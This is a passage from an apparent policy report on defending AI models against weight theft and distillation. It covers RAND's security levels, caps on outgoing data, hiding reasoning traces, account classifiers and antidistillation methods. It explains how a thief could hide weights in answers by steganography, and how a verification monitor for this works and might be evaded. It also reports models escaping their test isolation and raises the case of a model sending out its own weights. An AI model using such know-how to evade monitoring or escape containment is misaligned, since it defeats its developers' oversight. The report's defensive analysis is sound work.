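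Henderson and Lemley also object that the terms discourage honest research. An academic who trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how biases spread could be in breach if the model counts as a competitor, and few universities would want to take that risk. According to ConductAtlas, Google's general terms still forbid using its AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models, but don't precisely define that content. Providers could fix most of this with an exception for non-commercial research. Henderson and Lemley would go further and have legislatures, not companies, decide which uses of AI to forbid, though they accept that providers would then have fewer ways to stop misuse.

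The best-known objection is that AI companies are hypocritical to complain about copying. A line above Tangermann's article *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reads "They robbed the robbers". Fortune reported that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A judge had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, according to Business Standard's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*. The music publishers in that newer lawsuit want up to $150,000 per song, and Anthropic disputes their claims. OpenAI, Meta and Google face similar suits.

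Anthropic's treatment of novelists probably wouldn't defeat its contract claim against someone who opened an account under a false name, because American courts usually excuse a defendant for the claimant's misconduct only if that misconduct concerns the same dealings. Providers can also argue that their customers made them a promise, while most authors never asked their readers for one.

But the lawsuit authors brought against Anthropic suggests a fair standard. Alsup, who also decided that case, ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Under the same standard, Anthropic's customers could learn from answers they had bought honestly and would be liable for those they got by fraud. Providers could no longer enforce their ban on competing models, but could still act against false accounts and stolen credit cards.

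## Protecting model weights

Contracts can't stop someone from stealing a model's weights, because a thief has never agreed to them. The developer's own security can stop a theft without anyone having to identify the thief or persuade a foreign government to act, but no developer is publicly known to be able to keep out the most capable states.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, a scale that many people in the field now use. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. The classes range from amateurs to the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

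The researchers then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. Some are everyday hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve suppliers, bribery, eavesdropping or an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

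With the experts' help, the team scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each security level has to address the methods that score above 1 for the class of attacker it is meant to stop. Eight methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have overlooked them.

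| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, a yearly security review |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys, outside testers |
| SL3 | Organised criminals, industrial spies, insiders | Few copies, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
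| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware, nobody alone with the system, eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. RAND recommends more of them at higher security levels because states know of many software flaws that nobody else does.

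The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND offers the whole list as a guide rather than a standard.

### What developers claim

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its own security standard, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls and reports that 5.2 percent of employees work in security and related areas. RAND's SL3 calls for 5 percent of employees or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

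ASL-3 resembles SL3 but covers fewer insiders. It is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or employees who have that access or can request it, though these employees could copy the weights most easily. Anthropic says outside auditors made important suggestions about its initial design, but doesn't list them.

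Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend a security level for models with particular dangerous abilities. The recommended level is a target, and the framework doesn't show that Google has reached it.

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a co-leader of a group working on SL5 estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, because the companies don't publish such information, and their security may well have improved since.

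RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and several groups are now trying to change that. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, over 50 participants are helping to design a standard, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), deals mainly with buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead. The June update contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If its designers expect SL5 to take that long, it is unlikely that any developer had it in 2026.

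Governments started later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, lists talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework. NIST has also drafted its own guidance. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, explains that AI computing on this scale gives attackers openings that ordinary corporate security guidance may not cover.

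### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and the thief can choose the least protected one. RAND cites two leaks that did not require a break-in. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

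Under RAND's SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. At most 20 people may make copies, and 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Another 100 or so may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Setting up a copy in a new data centre requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

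Anthropic similarly requires employees who need access to model weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. A hacker who has stolen one employee's account can't reach the weights with that account alone.

These rules slow researchers down. Someone with an idea to test may have to wait for approval, and can't just copy the model to another server. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

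### Hardened interfaces

People can do a lot with a model without being able to read its weights. Customers, for example, just send and receive text. Researchers who want to train the model further need more access, so RAND suggests giving them two functions instead of the weights file. One runs data through the model and returns the output of its last layer. The other takes the corrections that training calculates for that output and passes them back through the model.

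Disabling the copy command isn't enough to protect model weights. If a harmless-looking function returns one weight at a time, an engineer could run it a trillion times and collect them all. An engineer who can choose any loss function can also choose ones whose results reveal the weights.

A good interface stops an insider, or a hacker who has taken over the insider's account, from stealing the weights. But much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so the developer has to rewrite those tools or have people use them in an isolated room.

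RAND also suggests letting approved researchers run any code they like but take out only 1 gigabyte of results each per month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but the 50 researchers in RAND's example could do it together in 20 months. The quota therefore works only if most of them are honest.

### Encryption while the model runs

Developers can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, anyone with full control of the machine can normally read them from its memory. Confidential computing can prevent this by sealing off part of the hardware, which holds the decryption key. That part runs only code the developer has checked and signed, and it releases only the model's answers. A dishonest administrator at a cloud company, or a hacker who has taken over the operating system, would see only encrypted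 weights.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step. In mid-2024, however, the technique was not ready for commercial use on AI chips and offered no protection against someone who physically opened the machine. Chipmakers still don't promise protection against physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on a sealed area in the server's main processor, which gives an attacker a second component to target.

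Engineers lose some freedom too, because they can't change the code that runs the model without another audit and signature. The audit matters because encryption won't help if the approved code itself leaks the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect than most secrets. As IAPS points out, nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A thief has to transfer the data, and the developer can limit how fast it leaves.

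A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying it takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{9}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

A thief who started in the evening would finish copying the model long before morning. If the developer capped unexplained outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, giving the security team more time to notice it. The cap has to apply to all the machines combined, because otherwise 10,000 servers could each send 100 megabytes and leak the whole model almost at once.

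A thief can reduce the amount of data to steal by compressing a model or taking only part of it. Models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, which halves the size of a one-terabyte model. Many large models are made up of parts called experts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

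*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows how a smaller file also improves the thief's chance of success. If the developer has a probability *p* of catching the theft on any given day, and the theft takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability

$$(1-p)^T$$

The table applies this formula to the 10-gigabyte cap, with an assumed 2 percent chance of detection each day.

| What the thief takes | Size | Days needed | Chance of success |
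|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, one byte per weight | 1,000 GB | 100 | 13% |
| The whole model, 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 50 | 36% |
| A quarter of the 4-bit model | 125 GB | 12.5 | 78% |
| A tenth of the full size, RAND's cautious assumption | 100 GB | 10 | 82% |

A developer that bases the cap on the size of the original file may therefore be much less safe than it thinks. Lowering the cap to 1 gigabyte a day would restore the 100 days even under RAND's cautious assumption.

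A strict cap on all traffic, however, would make a popular service impossible. RAND's example for SL4 limits the data leaving a protected facility each year, including answers to customers, to 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day. A 2,000-token answer takes up about 8 kilobytes, at roughly four bytes per token, so the facility could send only about 17,000 answers a day. Anthropic attributes an average of over a million exchanges a day to Alibaba alone. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they would harm legitimate use.

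Anthropic has begun limiting outgoing data but called its controls "preliminary" in 2025. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had already broken into its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed. One early benefit was that its staff had to work out what data was leaving and why. This can be difficult at scale, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

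### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief can hide the weights in the model's answers to customers, which a cap on unexplained traffic doesn't restrict. Suppose a hacker controls the server that runs the model, and an accomplice is a customer. The model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The hacker can instead choose tokens that encode the weights. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The accomplice then decodes the answer. Hiding a message this way is called steganography. Because the answer still reads normally, a filter that looks for long strings of numbers or strange wording won't find the message.

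*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect the theft of model weights. A starting number, called a seed, determines a computer's random choices. The developer records the seed with each question and answer. A separate, well-guarded server then checks a random sample of the answers against the same model and seed.

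An untampered answer should almost exactly match the checking server's own result. Small differences remain because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals. Occasionally this changes which of two close candidates the model picks as the next token. The checking server estimates how likely each token was, allowing for such differences, and flags those that are too unlikely. A hacker who wants to avoid detection can therefore alter only the few tokens that might also have varied in an untampered run.

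On a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information a hidden thief could send by a factor of more than 200. For a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. By then the model would have lost much of its commercial value. But if the thief needs only a tenth of the file, the theft would take about 20 days.

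The check takes fairly little computation. The server already has the complete answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one, which is typically three to ten times faster. The check also catches ordinary software bugs. False alarms could be more of a burden, because staff have to follow them up. The abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1 percent, but the main text gives 0.01 percent, which could mean a hundredfold difference in the number of alarms.

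The results also depend on the hacker being unable to tamper with the logs or the checking server, predict which answers the server will check, or send data another way, such as by varying the timing of replies. The models tested were also much smaller than a frontier model. Research on such checks is continuing, and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) draws on statistical tests that let a monitor look at the evidence after every answer while still controlling the false-alarm rate.

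### Screening insiders

Employees with access can do a lot of damage, so RAND's SL3 includes background checks on all staff and extensive screening every six months for people who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. A check at hiring isn't enough, because people's circumstances change. Linwei Ding, for example, was already working at Google when he began negotiating with a Chinese start-up.

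Colleagues may notice a problem before the security team does. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40 percent of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff need an easy way to report such behaviour, because prosecution can punish an insider after a theft but can't recover the weights.

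Screening is weaker against loyal employees whom a spy deceives. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for. A recruiter can pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or as someone trying to slow AI progress to an employee who fears it is too fast. Some spies also train people to apply for sensitive jobs, and these candidates may have nothing suspicious in their past.

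At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests and, for people with direct access to the weights, a programme modelled on the one for US nuclear weapons personnel. It would include some monitoring of employees. Companies that rely on openness between researchers would find this hard to accept, and RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

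### Physical isolation

Remote hackers can't easily reach a computer that isn't connected to the internet. Under RAND's SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network unless special hardware holds them. Staff remove the machines' cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and nobody works on the system alone. Several people must approve any data that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes can leave each month. Isolation stops most remote attacks, but the Stuxnet worm still got into Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers.

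Isolation slows work more than any of the other defences. Researchers have to come to the building, and engineers can't plug in a laptop to fix an urgent fault, even if the service is down. It is also unclear whether encrypted long-distance connections can withstand an attack by one of the most capable states. If they can't, a developer that trains one model across several data centres may have to carry the data between them on physical drives. Developers may not accept isolation unless someone else requires it or helps to pay for it.

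A completely isolated model also can't answer customers. In 2024 RAND suggested building tamper-proof devices that hold the weights and can only run the model or train it further, but knew of none that existed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole data centres built for the purpose. The design divides the system into zones and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between zones work as intended.

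Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks, and that its limits on outgoing data are a step in that direction. In several incidents in 2026, AI models got past the isolation around their test environments, which shows that developers' containment can fail even against their own systems. A model that tried to send out its own weights would be a kind of insider, and many of the defences against insiders would apply. However, the first version of the SL5 standard has no measures specific to that case.

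## Preventing copying through a model's answers

A developer can keep a model's weights secret, but it has to give customers the answers they pay for, so a copier can collect training data by becoming a customer. In 2026 American developers made this slower and more expensive, but a copier can always learn something from a model that is on sale.

Copiers are hard to spot because honest customers ask for the same things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists common ways to harvest a model's abilities, such as having it explain its reasoning on hard science problems, criticise someone else's reasoning, or grade answers and justify the grades, and notes that every method also has harmless uses. A teacher who has Claude mark essays sends requests much like those of a laboratory training a grading model. The provider therefore has to look at who is asking, how often, and what other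 accounts are doing.

### Identity checks and linked accounts

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended stronger identity checks in their September advisory, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited for false accounts, but it gave no figures for the effect. Honest customers lose some time and privacy to such checks, and a student or a tiny company without the right papers may lose access.

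A reseller with genuine documents can still pass the check, and so can a real customer who later sells the model's answers. This trade in answers makes distillation hard to stop entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Providers can learn more by linking accounts that share a payment method, send similar requests or are active at the same times. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts did all three. Moonshot used different types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

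Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts tied to distillation, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These numbers don't show how much copying the bans prevented, because proxy networks replace banned accounts with new ones. Speed matters more, since an account that lasts two hours can't collect many of the model's answers.

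OpenAI seems to have been slower in at least one case. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the campaign's earliest activity to the first week of July. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

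Linking accounts can also hurt honest customers. Colleagues at one firm may well share a credit card and an internet address. The agencies list round-the-clock use as a warning sign, but a company that runs software overnight shows the same pattern. They also list new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, which may happen when a programmer has a deadline.

### Classifiers and false alarms

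Developers also use classifiers, programs trained to recognise requests meant to extract a model's abilities. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic calls it about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons, and says it wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent.

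Even a low error rate causes trouble when copiers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 90 percent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 abusive accounts and 99,900 honest ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 10{,}000}{0.90 \times 10{,}000 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990{,}000} = \frac{9{,}000}{108{,}900} \approx 8\%$$

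A provider that banned every flagged account would ban eleven honest customers for each copier and still miss 1,000 copiers. An example of this size is plausible, since Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year for violations of all kinds.

| Detector | Honest accounts flagged | Abusive accounts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 99,900 | 9,000 | 8% |
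| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,990 | 9,000 | 47% |
| The first detector, then a second check with the same error rates | 999 | 8,100 | 89% |

The last row is correct only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. That is optimistic, because when one classifier flags an honest request, another often will too. Linking accounts helps in a similar way. In a group of 100 abusive accounts, the first detector would flag about 90, compared with about one in a group of 100 unrelated honest accounts. But if the honest accounts all belong to one company doing unusual work, the detector might flag most of them.

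A provider should therefore treat a single flag as a reason to block one request or ask for identification, and ban only accounts with more evidence against them. The agencies also suggest sending suspected copiers to a less capable model without telling them. With the first detector, 99,900 honest customers would pay for a frontier model and get a worse one.

Anthropic's 0.1 percent figure probably refers to requests rather than accounts, since its classifier judges requests. If so, and if the rate is exactly 0.1 percent, a developer who sends 1,000 unrelated requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Losing the account would be more serious than the nuisance of losing one answer, because it could shut down the developer's product.

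### Rate limits and charges

A rate limit caps how much an account can use a model in a given period. Anthropic puts usage caps on persistent abusers, and the agencies advise providers to watch for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. Nobody has published how much these caps alone reduce copying.

Copiers get round a cap on requests by spreading them over many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked actors in June came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a programmer can exceed in a morning. Some accounts were surely busier than that, because others won't have lasted the whole period. Still, a cap low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped a lot of ordinary work.

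Rate limits do even less against small-scale copying. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of distillation defences, considers a copier who needs only a few thousand queries, at a cost of tens of dollars. A few thousand answers wouldn't reproduce a frontier model, but they could be enough to copy one skill. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers, for example, used about 5,000.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This makes repeated attempts expensive for a copier, but an honest customer occasionally pays for a request that the classifier blocked by mistake.

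Anthropic also loses money by turning away paid traffic, which it says amounts to trillions of tokens. At the price assumed earlier, $20 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $20 million, though much of the traffic may have been input text, which is cheaper.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning traces, the most valuable text for a copier. Anthropic's programming interface returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software can't read them, but it sends them back with the next message so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that because Claude itself can read the blocks, someone who altered the earlier part of a conversation could get Claude to print them. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in September, the operators also manipulated the model into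 reproducing its own reasoning, without breaking any encryption.

Anthropic's system now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. The check applies to all users of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On some models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so a copier whom Anthropic has banned can't easily continue the harvested conversations from another account.

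OpenAI made similar changes. Its system drops the hidden reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and classifiers look for reasoning that leaks when the model calls an outside tool, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the clearest measurement. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. When they tried to recover reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent between the two models. The test used six attacking models, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

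If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a copier needs an average of 1/*p* attempts for each trace, or about two at 54 percent and 500 at 0.2 percent. A copier with automated tools could still make 500 attempts, so the safeguard works much better if the provider also bans accounts quickly and charges for failed attempts. Real copiers may do better or worse than OpenAI's test attackers.

In October, Anthropic claimed a 90 to 99 percent reduction in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. The figure comes from real traffic, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. KultureGeek notes that no one independent has audited the result, and Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold against new techniques.

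It is also unclear how much a copier loses without the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. The first student's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the second's included only what a customer sees, such as summaries of the reasoning. After this first round of training, the first student usually did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. After that, OKDiario reports, the first student was ahead only at the highest level of computing power tested, and behind at lower levels. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. But its result suggests that a copier can do fairly well with summaries and more training.

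In its February letter to Congress, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had already moved beyond extracting reasoning to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Hiding a model's reasoning causes problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by summarising its earlier messages, which now triggers Anthropic's error. Developers can rewrite the program to use Anthropic's own summarising tool, or let the system discard the affected reasoning, but Claude may then use significantly more tokens. O'Shei, a software blogger, objects to hiding the reasoning at all, arguing that users pay for it and that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This objection is serious for a company that lets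 a model change its files or databases, and a summary of the reasoning only partly answers it.

### Answers that train a copy badly

A provider could show its model's reasoning if the text were useful to readers but harmful to a model trained on it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes producing such text by changing how the provider's model picks each token.

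The provider can't know what student the copier will use, so it keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It works out how to change the proxy's weights so that the proxy gets worse at some task, such as mathematics. Then it makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts that copy's weights slightly in the harmful direction. For each possible next token, the provider compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

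$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here *v* is the token, *θ_P* stands for the proxy's weights, *g* is the harmful direction (the gradient of the proxy's loss on the task) and *ε* is a small number. If the harmed copy likes a token more than the original does, then training on that token pushes the proxy towards the harmed version. The teacher gives such tokens extra weight when it chooses:

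$$P(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p(v \mid \theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

The first term is the teacher's normal preference, with a temperature *τ* that controls how random its choices are. *λ* controls the strength of the poison. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "then" 0.4, and their scores are −1 and +1. If *τ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5, the new weights are 0.6 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.36 and 0.4 × e^(0.5) ≈ 0.66. After rescaling, "then" has a probability of about 0.64 and becomes the more likely choice. Either word would be acceptable to the reader. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a million would stay very unlikely unless the provider greatly increased *λ*.

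Savani and colleagues tested this with a teacher of 7 billion weights, and a proxy and a student from different model families with about 3 billion weights each. The teacher could still solve 70 percent of the test problems while training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

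Later work found that the method makes answers worse for readers than the accuracy figures suggest. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the poisoned traces often contain ungrammatical passages, nonsense tokens and loops of repeated words. These put off honest readers and also let a copier recognise the poisoned text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows a trace that switches to another language in reply to an English question. The method also needs extra computation for every token, because the proxy must run alongside the teacher. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) adds that strong protection often makes the answers notably less accurate.

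Rewriting a trace after the model has finished it avoids some of these problems. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), people checked that the rewritten traces kept the original information. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting cut the student's accuracy by up to 61.3 percent while maintaining or improving the teacher's. But its experiments mostly covered students that only imitate the text, and real copiers can also use other methods.

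Reinforcement learning also breaks antidistillation sampling, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This makes sense, because a student model rewarded for correct results can unlearn flaws it picked up from the traces. The paper tested antidistillation sampling on very small models, with half a billion weights in the student, so the result may not fully apply to large ones. A copier also needs chips for the extra training, as well as tasks whose results a computer can check. Poisoned answers might therefore work better as a defence in legal writing than in mathematics.

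*DistillGuard* tested nine versions of defences that alter a model's output, and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest copier. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows that whether antidistillation sampling is judged effective depends on the kind of access the copier has and the number of queries it can make. A defence's reported success rate is therefore not very informative unless the developer also states those assumptions.

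### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark can help to prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider adds a faint pattern to its model's answers, and another model trained on enough of those answers picks up the pattern. The provider then queries the suspected copy and checks its answers for the pattern.

Suppose the teacher model uses one of two equally good words slightly more often in certain kinds of sentence. An unrelated model would use that word about 500 times in 1,000 such sentences. If the suspect model uses it 600 times, the excess is over six standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. Someone reading a single answer would not notice the difference, so the method does little harm to honest users.

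In the trace-rewriting experiments, the watermark remained detectable in the student with almost no false alarms. It also survived when the copier filtered or paraphrased the traces, and those steps greatly reduced the student's accuracy. *RAPID* (2026), which deals with image generators, expresses less confidence that ordinary watermarks survive retraining. It also points out that the copier already has its model by the time anyone finds the mark.

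Late proof could still be useful, because governments and courts need evidence before they impose penalties. Neutral experts could test an open-weight model for the pattern without reading a provider's customer logs. But they couldn't tell how the answers got into the training data. A company might have bought them through false accounts, or collected them from web pages where other customers had posted them.

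### Sharing information between developers

A copier who loses access to one model can go to another provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can warn each other about copiers through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg reported the arrangement in April 2026, in an article carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

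Security companies have long exchanged details of attackers in this way. If Anthropic finds a payment card or an internet address behind a group of false accounts, OpenAI can look for the same one among its own customers. Nobody has published a measurement of how many campaigns the sharing has stopped.

Antitrust law makes the companies cautious, because competitors who jointly refuse customers can look like a cartel, even if they have a good reason. The people who spoke to Bloomberg wanted clearer guidance from the government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 had called for a centre for exchanging such information. Sharing could also harm honest customers, who could lose access to several models at once because of one company's false alarm.

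Copiers seem to have moved between providers that autumn. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, and used Astra's output to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data to support it. It is consistent with OpenAI's own test, in which more than half of the attacks on Astra's original safeguards worked. If the report is true, some of the copying counted in Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent figure moved to a competitor instead of stopping.

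### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence that the defences have slowed anyone down is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, that month. Two people familiar with the matter said it was late, and one of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

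Safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, according to a person who knows its operations. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distill, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's. Google was already part of the sharing arrangement in April, but Bloomberg didn't name Meta as a participant.

The same report says that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could double, from six months to a year or more, if the company loses all its overseas computing power under the November export rule. That would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027. This forecast is about the effect of losing chips rather than the effect of safeguards.

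All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the key claim about GLM-5.5 comes from only one. Neither company responded to Reuters. The chip rule also makes the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate. It took effect on 19 November, the month GLM-5.5 was due, and one source expects it to delay the model further, into 2027. A model that size could also easily have run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

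Z.AI is probably the clearer case of the two. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, whereas Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. The new rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so it can hardly have caused most of that delay. Moonshot's case shows that safeguards at two companies can lead a copier to switch to other companies' models rather than stop copying. If Google and Meta closed off their models as well, Moonshot would have to learn from weaker ones or do more of the work itself.

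## What putting technical defence first would require

The reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot suggest that developers' defences can slow copiers down, but each developer still decides how much to spend on security. A government that put technical defence first would set a minimum level of security, help companies reach it, and pay for defences that no company would fund alone. The table lists seven parts of such a policy, most of which were voluntary or incomplete at the end of 2026.

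| Part | Who would have to act | What exists at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
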